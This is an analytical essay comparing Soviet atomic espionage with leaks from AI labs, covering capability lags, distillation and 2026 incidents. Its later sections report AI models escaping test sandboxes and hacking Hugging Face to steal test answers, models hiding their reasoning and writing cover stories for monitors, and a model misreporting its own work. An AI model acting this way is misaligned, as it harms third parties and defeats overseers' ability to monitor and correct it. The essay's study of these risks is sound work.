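American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a report issued five days before the test that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. Even two years of help from spies would explain only about half of the error. The analysts' main mistake was to think the Soviet Union had too little uranium. A source inside a German chemical plant reported that the plant was making 30 tons of purified calcium a month, when the whole United States made at most five tons a year. The plant was shipping calcium to a Soviet uranium works, and the amount implied far more uranium than the analysts thought possible, but they trusted prewar geological surveys instead. An AI company that plans to use part of its lead to be more careful could similarly misjudge how long that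 lead is.

Hiroshima did more than the spies to start the Soviet crash programme. In May 1945, after years of intelligence reports, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority, and by 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

Stalin had known about the American project for years, but he began to race only after the bomb had destroyed a city. This fits badly with Kokotajlo's expectation that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear. The war with Germany explains part of the delay, because Stalin had few resources to spare until it ended. Still, a secret report of an AI surge might do less to start a race than a public demonstration of what the new model can do.

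### Did a shorter monopoly make the world safer?

The journalist David Lindorff argues in Scheer's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) that Hall and Fuchs made the world safer by ending the monopoly. Some Soviet weapons scientists believed their own work had also made the world safer. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights, believed the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. Another designer told Gusterson that he could sleep again after the 1949 test: "Finally, we were safe from the Americans."

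Fear of retaliation restrained later leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev each wrote that the other understood what a war would mean. Holloway thinks this understanding helped, but also that the crisis came very close to disaster.

The spies brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. They prevented a war only if the United States would have started one around 1950 or 1951 had it still been the only country with the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the West was not inclined to exploit its advantage through preventive war. Holloway also describes a Russian study which found that the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs America had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, with hydrogen bombs and about 5,000 weapons in all, America could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive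 desert. A monopoly lasting until 1957 would have been much more dangerous, but the estimates of time saved do not suggest that the Soviet Union would have taken that long without spies.

Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. Holloway explains that Stalin wanted to show he could not be intimidated, because he thought the Americans would otherwise keep trying. The monopoly seems to have given the United States less power over him than Hall had feared. Some accounts say that having the bomb made Stalin bolder in Korea, where war broke out ten months after the Soviet test, but he had already confronted the United States without it.

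### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test and the discovery of the spying helped start a second race, to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful. In late 1949 the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission unanimously opposed building one. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered work on it to continue, four days after Fuchs had signed a confession. Hirsch and Mathews are unsure whether the confession affected that order, but they say news of the spying definitely influenced a second order six weeks later, for an all-out programme.

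Many Americans came to believe that Fuchs had given away the hydrogen bomb. He had passed on the results of a secret 1946 conference about the "Super", a design championed by the physicist Edward Teller. Within months of Truman's decision, new calculations showed that the Super would not work. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that Soviet scientists who relied on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way. The United States was hurrying partly because of a leak that had given its rival almost nothing useful. An AI company that discovers a theft will also have to guess what the thief has gained. If it overestimates this, its reaction may speed up the race more than the theft does.

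Truman's public announcement of his decision then prompted Moscow to act. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in summer 1949, but Beria, busy with the atomic test, did nothing. He asked for draft decrees as soon as he learned of the announcement, and Stalin signed them in late February. A review of Holloway's book in The Independent concludes that American restraint would not have stopped the race, because Soviet research had its own momentum. Sakharov had already thought of a different design without using Fuchs's information. But the decrees suggest the programme would have had a lower priority for some time if Truman had kept quiet.

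Without the spies, a Soviet atomic test in 1950 or 1951 would probably have led to a similar American decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. But Bethe thought that, with the extra time, the calculations that ruled out the Super could have come before Truman's decision, and that their results would have led nearly every scientist to give up. The design that worked came from what he called "a series of accidents".

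Espionage is harder to blame for the size of the later arsenals. The United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons by 1960, while the Soviet Union probably had about a tenth as many. According to Holloway, the Soviet leadership decided to match the American number only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, mainly because it wanted the United States to treat it as an equal.

### Hidden from Congress but not from Stalin

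AI Futures Project says that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did, and that the project's leaders feared Congress would cut off their money. The essay cites no source, but its comparison of Stalin and Congress is broadly right. A few congressional leaders learned about the bomb in 1944, while most members voted for its funding without knowing what it was for. Soviet intelligence told Beria to expect the first test, of a plutonium bomb, on 10 July 1945, with the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the bomb was several times as powerful as predicted.

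Stalin's knowledge had limits, though. Holloway has seen no evidence that he knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and thinks Hiroshima surprised him.

The comparison also leaves out Germany, the country the project was racing against. The British study that reached Moscow in 1941 never reached Berlin. When German physicists interned in England heard about the bombing of Hiroshima, their leader, Werner Heisenberg, at first doubted that the bomb was atomic. The project kept its secrets from its main enemy but not from an ally that had sympathisers inside it. China may well learn of an American AI surge, but that will depend on whom it can recruit and what it can hack.

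An American advisory committee recommended telling Stalin about the bomb before using it, but Truman told him only of a weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway thinks that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, but that an open statement might have left less distrust. Such a statement would also have given away little, since Stalin already knew about the project.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

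Some physicists worried that the first bomb might fuse nitrogen in the air, and that the heat would spread the reaction around the world. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, say that Teller privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. Those calculations showed that a catastrophe was very unlikely, because the air would lose heat faster than the reaction produced it. Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until the test was over.

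Emery and colleagues think the project went ahead partly because the government did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. But the test took place two months after Germany surrendered. They cite the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who found that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

A very small group had accepted a risk to everyone on Earth without asking anyone else. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside a secret AGI project, with "fewer calculations and more speculation". But the physicists were right, so the episode does not show that secret reviews miss dangers.

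The Super is better evidence of that problem. It raised a similar question, whether fusion would produce heat faster than the fuel lost it. The Los Alamos group got the answer wrong in 1946, and the mistake lasted until 1950. Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant, working separately from the main group, found that the bomb would need far more of a scarce form of hydrogen than Teller had estimated. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that the reaction probably would not spread. This supports having independent reviewers, but Ulam and Fermi were insiders working in secret. More checking inside an AI lab might find some errors without a leak, if the lab's leaders allowed it.

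### How an AI model differs from a bomb

Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union knowledge, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. The spies' information was more like stolen algorithmic secrets than stolen weights. A state with stolen weights would be limited mainly by its computing power, as Brundage argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

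The United States once relied on a shortage of uranium in much the same way. In December 1945 Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union found enough once it searched seriously. Chips should be easier to control because they can't be mined, but a country that makes them a national priority may still obtain more than its rivals expect.

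A bomb also cannot design a better bomb, and Habryka accepted this objection to his own comparison with nuclear arsenals. Espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and that gain did not grow, but the gain from stealing a model that does AI research might. A monopoly on AI could also be more dangerous than one on the bomb. The United States could not dominate the Soviet Union during its four years as the only country with the bomb, but a four-year lead in self-improving AI might be overwhelming.

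Extra bombs lose value once a country has enough to destroy its enemy. In 1954 Kurchatov and other scientists warned that a war with as few as 50 to 100 hydrogen bombs could end all life on Earth. The Soviet Union could therefore deter the United States with far fewer weapons than the United States had. Extra AI capability may remain useful for longer, since more and better models can do more research, run more cyberattacks and produce more goods. A follower with a stolen model and a tenth of the leader's chips might not be able to deter the leader the way a small nuclear force can.

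In the same volume, James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country with weaker AI would still be very hard to invade, so keeping peace between the great powers would be a weaker reason to welcome a theft. But nuclear weapons would not protect people from a government that used AI against its own citizens, which was part of what Hall feared.

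Deterrence also works better when each side knows roughly what the other has. Kreps notes that governments can see and count nuclear hardware, but that software can be copied or hidden. If a rival stole the weights, the leader might not know, and neither side could easily tell how far the other had improved the model. The stolen model might also be misaligned, a problem the Soviet Union did not have with a copied bomb.

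### What one case can support

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet test, but this is weak evidence that the leak was safe. The world would probably have avoided nuclear war during the Cold War whether the chance of one was 1% or 30%, so the fact that it did does little to show which figure is closer to the truth.

The case shows that a determined state can get secrets out of a heavily guarded project, and that losing a monopoly need not lead to war. It is much weaker evidence about whistleblowers, because Fuchs and Hall told a rival government but not the American public. Their spying gave no legislator, journalist or independent scientist a chance to question the project.

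## How fast capability spreads without a theft

Fuchs and Hall could save the Soviet Union a year or two only because it would otherwise have needed that much longer to build a bomb. A leak from an AI lab likewise can't remove more than the lab's lead. In Levin's example, the leader loses 18 months to a theft. If the rival could catch up by itself in six weeks, the leader would lose only those six weeks.

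Researchers have measured how far one company's internal models are ahead of its public ones, and how long models that anyone can download take to match the best commercial ones, but nobody has measured a lab's lead during a capability surge.

### Internal models and public ones

The *internal-external gap* is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best it offers the public. The most detailed figures are for Anthropic, and come from internal data that METR analysed in autumn 2026. METR's chart shows each internal model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, dated from the day most employees could use the model. The research group Epoch AI built the original index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On Epoch's scale, the first GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. In *Are the last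 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how the two versions differ, but guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses this chart to calculate the gap for each day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when the public model Fable was unavailable.

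Five points could be worth two and a half months of progress or about five. The lower figure comes from Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. The higher one comes from OpenAI's pace, since it took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which are also about 8 points apart. Both conversions assume that a point means much the same on the two indexes. The lower figure is probably closer for Anthropic, which was moving unusually fast. Todd reports that Anthropic's Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two on the company's own index.

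The average may not be typical either. The period begins with an early version of Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the general public, and ends before the far more powerful models that people described to Mills in November. Counting from the day most employees had access also leaves out any earlier time when only a small team was using a model.

Companies delayed releasing some earlier models for longer. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, note that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI also kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. They think competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner, but they expect longer delays if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put that company safely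 ahead.

Internal scores can also change how outsiders read the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the internal models rule out the argument that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its usual rate. Someone who sees only public models could still make that argument. Adding the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9. This change is small relative to the uncertainty, since METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Still, outsiders would have learned from a leak of the internal scores alone that the acceleration was continuing.

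### How long open-weight models take to catch up

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, so its release shows when a given level of capability became available to everyone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag for each major open-weight model as the time from the first day a commercial model had matched its score to the day the open-weight model came out.

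Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI uses its general index, and has separately compared models on hacking and on spatial reasoning, which it tests with photographs of IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that are not public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits curves to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person.

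| Open-weight models | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 130 days |
| Kimi K3, at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo, at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 175 days |
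| Best models since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch's hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Models tested by September 2026 | IKEA furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Best models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Best models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Best models, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |

The lag of open-weight models is smallest at release and grows every day until the next one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. By then it scored 337 on the index, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

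The private benchmarks suggest that public scores overstate how capable open-weight models are. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, but this is much harder when they have never seen the questions. On this evidence, a lag of three or four months on a general index might be closer to eight months on unfamiliar work.

It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI earlier put it at three months, or about 7 points, so its newer figure suggests a slight widening. Mozilla's fitted curves suggest the lag is shrinking, because the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but two fitted curves seem like weak evidence for that forecast.

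In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander says open-weight models are about six months behind the leading companies' models, and have been for several years. His figure is rough, but it falls between the estimates from general indexes and those from private benchmarks. He sees the lag as time to prepare defences. If the leading companies learned to control their own models while open-weight models remained dangerous, they would have about six months to warn people and prepare.

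All these comparisons start from a public release. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic's internal models are two to five months ahead of its public ones, an open-weight developer three months behind on public scores could be five to eight months behind the internal models. The developer may also have a better unreleased model, which would narrow the gap.

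The leading companies are closer to one another, though not in every area. Epoch AI found that in hacking, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. A leak of Anthropic's hacking methods that spring might therefore have saved OpenAI four or five months in hacking, even if the two companies were nearly equal in other areas.

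### Catching up by using the leader's models

These lags are short partly because followers can use what the leader sells. Anthropic says three Chinese labs collected 16 million exchanges from Claude through fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 per account, few enough that any one account might have looked like an ordinary heavy user. These figures don't measure how much the exchanges improved the labs' models. The American agencies judge that distillation significantly shortens development, but neither source estimates by how many months.

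Buck and Anders think open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation. If so, their models' scores understate how far behind their own training methods are. During a hidden surge, they would have nothing new to copy and might fall back to the slower pace of their own research, so the lags in the table could be much too short.

A company that is behind may also benefit from a released model without copying it. Suppose the leading company uses each of its models to build the next, and sells access to the fourth. A competitor can then use that model to design a fifth, without having paid for the research behind the first three. If AI does most of the research, the leader gives up much of its lead by selling access to its best model.

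The leading lab has several ways to keep its capability from spreading. It can keep its best model for itself, sell a weaker one, limit how much each customer may use it, or forbid customers to develop competing models with it. That ban would be hard to enforce, since ordinary programming and AI research look much alike. Keeping the best model internal works better, but the lab gives up revenue.

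A follower's supply of chips limits what it can do with a leader's model. Alexander remembers fearing in 2016 that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy become a leading lab. But most people with an open-weight model can use it and cannot improve on it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have. So perhaps only a handful of companies and governments can build on a leader's released model, and they are also the ones most likely to be racing.

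### When rivals make the same discovery

Competitors can sometimes match each other's capabilities without a leak or a released model. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published in early December 2026, describes how each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods.

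If one of the two companies had leaked its method to the other a few weeks earlier, the other would have gained little. A leak to a criminal group or a foreign government could have done much more harm, because they may not have had the method already. The case also suggests that keeping a discovery secret protects people only until another lab makes the same discovery. That protection is still useful if it gives people time to replace the weak cryptography.

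But one case is weak evidence of how often discoveries coincide. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weakness. Two companies with similar findings also have an obvious reason to announce them together, while a company that made such a discovery alone might say nothing.

Buck and Anders describe two older discoveries that spread at very different speeds. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which say how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them, so those competitors would have learned nothing from a leak. By contrast, OpenAI had the reasoning method behind o1 by November 2023 and kept it secret until September 2024. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies knew about it too.

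The open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, about four months after o1 and 14 months after OpenAI had the method internally. That timing suggests competitors moved quickly once they could see that reasoning models worked. A convincing leak in late 2023 might have started them earlier, even without technical details. This is uncertain, though, because o1's release gave competitors a working product to study as well as the news.

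### What inside information is worth

A leak of information would bring outsiders closer to what employees know. Buck and Anders try to quantify this gap by asking how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful, for making AI go well, as a job at a leading AI company. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median answer from company staff Buck had asked.

The 2.5-month figure is easy to misapply to leaks. Buck already hears a good deal from friends in the industry, so a legislator or an ordinary reader would learn much more from the same documents than he would. A technical employee also doesn't see everything. Buck and Anders estimate that taking such a job closes more than half of the information gap between a researcher like Buck and the company's chief executive. The figure also measures how useful the information is for safety, and a competitor might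 value it quite differently. Buck and Anders consider alignment techniques the most valuable inside knowledge and training algorithms the least, because the public models and research already reveal most of what matters for safety.

That number predates METR's investigation at Anthropic, which gives some reason to think it is now too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's team and Greenblatt are about as well informed as outsiders get. But six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, so some of what looked like secret knowledge was public information that people had not believed.

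### The same lag during a surge

A four-month lag is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. Planned Obsolescence makes this point about the leading companies, and Mozilla's figures show how large the effect could be. If closed models are 4.4 months ahead and the length of task they can complete doubles every 5.5 months, they can complete tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If progress sped up for everyone and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, that ratio would be about 3 at twice the pace, 16 at five times the pace, and 256 at ten times.

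If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows as well, and the usual way of measuring it understates how long the follower would need to catch up. Suppose a follower starts four months behind and continues at its old pace, while the leader doubles its own. A year later, the follower has reached a level that the leader passed eight months earlier, so Raschka's method would give a lag of eight months. But the follower would need another 16 months to reach the leader's present level, so a theft would save it twice as much time as the measured lag.

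These examples extend current trends a long way. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI similarly warns that the acceleration it has measured since 2024 may be smaller for work that is hard to check.

Inside information would also become more valuable. At ten times today's pace, 2.5 months of foresight would cover as much progress as 25 months do now. Buck and Anders worry that companies would be most secretive during this period, and that the public might hear about decisions only after they were irreversible.

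Faster progress also weakens Alexander's reasons for staying neutral about open-weight models. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so a small attack would frighten governments into acting in time. He accepts that such attacks are rare and that none might happen in between. Going from twice to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. If attackers' effectiveness doubled every 5.5 months, that would take four years, which leaves governments a fair chance of seeing a warning, but at ten times the pace it would take only five months.

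### Are followers less careful?

Moonshot, which is trying to catch up, gave up some capability for safety when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. People who argue against leaks usually assume that whoever catches up will be less careful than the leader. Participants who were behind in the laboratory game did take more risks, but Moonshot's behaviour does not fit this pattern neatly.

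But the reduction was small. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. As Alexander points out, anyone can also retrain an open-weight model to hack. Doing so might recover some of what Moonshot removed.

Other open-weight models can already do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

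Anthropic limited access to Mythos and then put filters around the public version, Fable 5. Even a careful developer can't do either once it publishes its weights, because it no longer controls how people run the model. So the risk from these followers may come more from their choice to publish than from indifference to safety. A follower that kept its weights private could use the same filters as Anthropic. Not all followers are foreign start-ups. Amazon released Ergo about six months behind the leading commercial models, and it faces much the same laws and public scrutiny as the American leaders.

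The leaders' own caution is also open to question. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. METR was inside the company at the time and found it improving its models about twice as fast as before. Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy, but his wish for caution had not yet slowed Anthropic itself.

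Moonshot's data removal is evidence only about misuse. Catching a model that deceives its developers takes different work, such as testing it for hidden goals and monitoring what it does inside the company. Alexander thinks nobody knows how to align AI yet, so careless followers are not ruining a situation that the leaders have under control. If he is right, the leader's extra care does less to reduce risk than it appears to, at least until somebody finds a method that works. After that, a follower that caught up without the method would be much more dangerous than the leader, even if it had copied every other precaution.

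## Leaks and exposures of unreleased models in 2026

In 2026 the public learned about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI through careless publishing, a company that some of the models had attacked, and insiders who talked to reporters. None of these cases revealed one lab far ahead of all the others, and nobody is known to have obtained a leading model's weights in any of them. They still give some evidence of what governments, rivals and the labs do after a leak.

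| Date | What became public | How it got out | What outsiders could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic's Mythos model and the plan for releasing it | Anthropic left drafts on an open server | Nothing |
| 31 March | The source code of Claude Code | Anthropic published it by mistake | The software around the model |
| 16–21 July | OpenAI models under test had broken into Hugging Face | The victim announced the attack, then OpenAI identified its models | Nothing |
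| 26 September | The labs were investigating tens of thousands of incidents | Unnamed sources told Axios | Nothing |
| 28 September | OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it | Nothing |
| 24 November | Many staff thought unreleased models unsafe to release | More than two dozen people told Axios | Nothing |

### Two accidents at Anthropic

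Anthropic's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it as private. By March, anyone who knew how to request them could open almost 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft described Mythos as its most powerful model so far and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company closed off the files after Fortune contacted it, and confirmed that a few customers were testing the model. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the files did not involve its AI systems or its security architecture.

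Twelve days later Anthropic announced that it would keep Mythos from the general public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The leak probably didn't cause this caution, because the leaked draft already set out a slow release, starting with a small group and giving people who defend computer systems a head start. The leak probably changed little beyond when the public heard about Mythos.

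On 31 March Anthropic published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, when it meant to publish only the finished program. The roughly 500,000 lines included the tool's "harness", the software that gives the model instructions for using other programs and limits what it does, but no model weights. Nolan explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) that a competitor could study the harness to improve its own product. A security researcher warned that the code might help skilled attackers get around safeguards.

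This case came closer to a leak of capability than any other that year. A harness makes an existing model better at programming, which is a large part of AI research, though it doesn't help anyone train a stronger model. It is hard to judge how much competitors gained, because a company that copied the code would have little reason to say so.

Anthropic had leaked code from the same tool in a similar way in February 2025. These repeated accidents suggest that a lab's written secrets are hard to protect even when nobody is trying to steal them. The accidents are weaker evidence about model weights, which Brundage considers easier to protect.

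### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. It did not know whose model was responsible until OpenAI said on 21 July that the breach was caused by its own models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been giving several models a hacking test in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers, though nobody had told them to.

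OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never planned to release, so ordinary users would never have had the chance to discover the fault. Some OpenAI staff did have that chance in late May, when an internal team saw a model leaving messages for other models and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July.

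That supports Kokotajlo's claim that secret projects miss dangers, although the problem here was slightly different, because somebody had noticed the danger but the warning did not reach the people who could act on it. A leak in late May might have prevented the break-in, but so might a clear rule about whom to tell inside the company. OpenAI has since written stricter rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

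In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, the commentator Linch thinks the public was lucky to find out, partly because Hugging Face went public and OpenAI then probably felt it had to disclose its role. Events partly support this. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, so the company would probably have discovered what its models were doing anyway. According to Willison, it learned that they had attacked Hugging Face when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials, which Hugging Face had already done because the attacker had used them. By then OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, but it could have tried to avoid disclosing that its models were behind it.

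The models had also got into OpenAI's own research systems. If they had gone no further, no outsider could have reported anything.

The news had its most useful effect at Anthropic, which went back to check whether its own models had ever escaped unnoticed. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations, starting in April. Without the publicity, OpenAI could still have repaired its own systems, but Anthropic would have had much less reason to look. People who favour such leaks hope they will lead rivals to check their own safety, as this one did.

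Publicity may also have got more detail out of OpenAI. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's much shorter one. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, the same day as an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The unflattering comparison may have pushed OpenAI to publish sooner, or OpenAI may have needed those five weeks to find out what had happened.

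Politicians responded within a month. Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI asking them to explain the escapes, and called for hearings, according to Rozen's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) counted 51 signatures on the two letters in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Alabama opened an investigation, according to a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

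More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies also published an open letter on 28 July, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter may not have been a response to the break-in, despite its date. It was mainly about AI systems building their own successors, and its organisers may have started on it before the break-in.

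Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to deal with the attack because of restrictions on the leading American models, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*. The victim was better off in this case because a developer outside the leading American labs was not too far behind them, whereas people who worry about leaks mostly picture capability spreading to attackers.

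### Two reports in September

On 26 September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by leading models. The cases included attempts to escape test environments and avoid monitoring. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave.

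The leaked total is more alarming than a published rate but less useful for judging risk, because it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the companies ran. Anthropic had just reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not pass any other way. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs, and Mills's sources said the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more. The total could therefore mean that the models misbehave more than outsiders thought, or that the companies test them a great deal.

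Two days after the leak, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the request cites Mills's reporting. Few of the year's official actions can be tied so directly to a leak. However, the leak strengthened an existing case. Florida had first sued OpenAI in June, and its motion also relied on the Hugging Face attack, other break-ins and complaints about how ChatGPT treats children.

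On the day of Florida's request, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This was partly an announcement, since Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper an interview. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Jain said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI publicly confirmed the decision the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

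OpenAI had made the decision before the newspaper reported it, so the report cannot have caused it. Fear of a later leak might have contributed, because a company that expects its test results to get out has an extra reason not to release a model that failed them, particularly after a summer like OpenAI's. But Jain gave safety reasons, and OpenAI's public statements don't show whether fear of a leak also played a part.

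### The staff warnings of November

The people who spoke to Mills in November described a gap between internal and public models. They also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

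If the account is right, monitoring models' reasoning, one of the companies' main safeguards, is becoming less effective. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that software for reading its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on those tests. Such software would be much less useful against a model that hides its plans.

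Outsiders have few ways to check these claims. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but Mills's sources are anonymous and the article includes no logs or test results. More than two dozen people are unlikely to share one personal grievance, though many of them may have heard the same internal discussions. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety, and may have spoken up to pressure them. But the claims could also benefit the companies financially. Both had been preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios described in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and some investors might be impressed to hear that a company's best model is too powerful to release.

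Neither company disputed the main claim in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that harmed its own interests.

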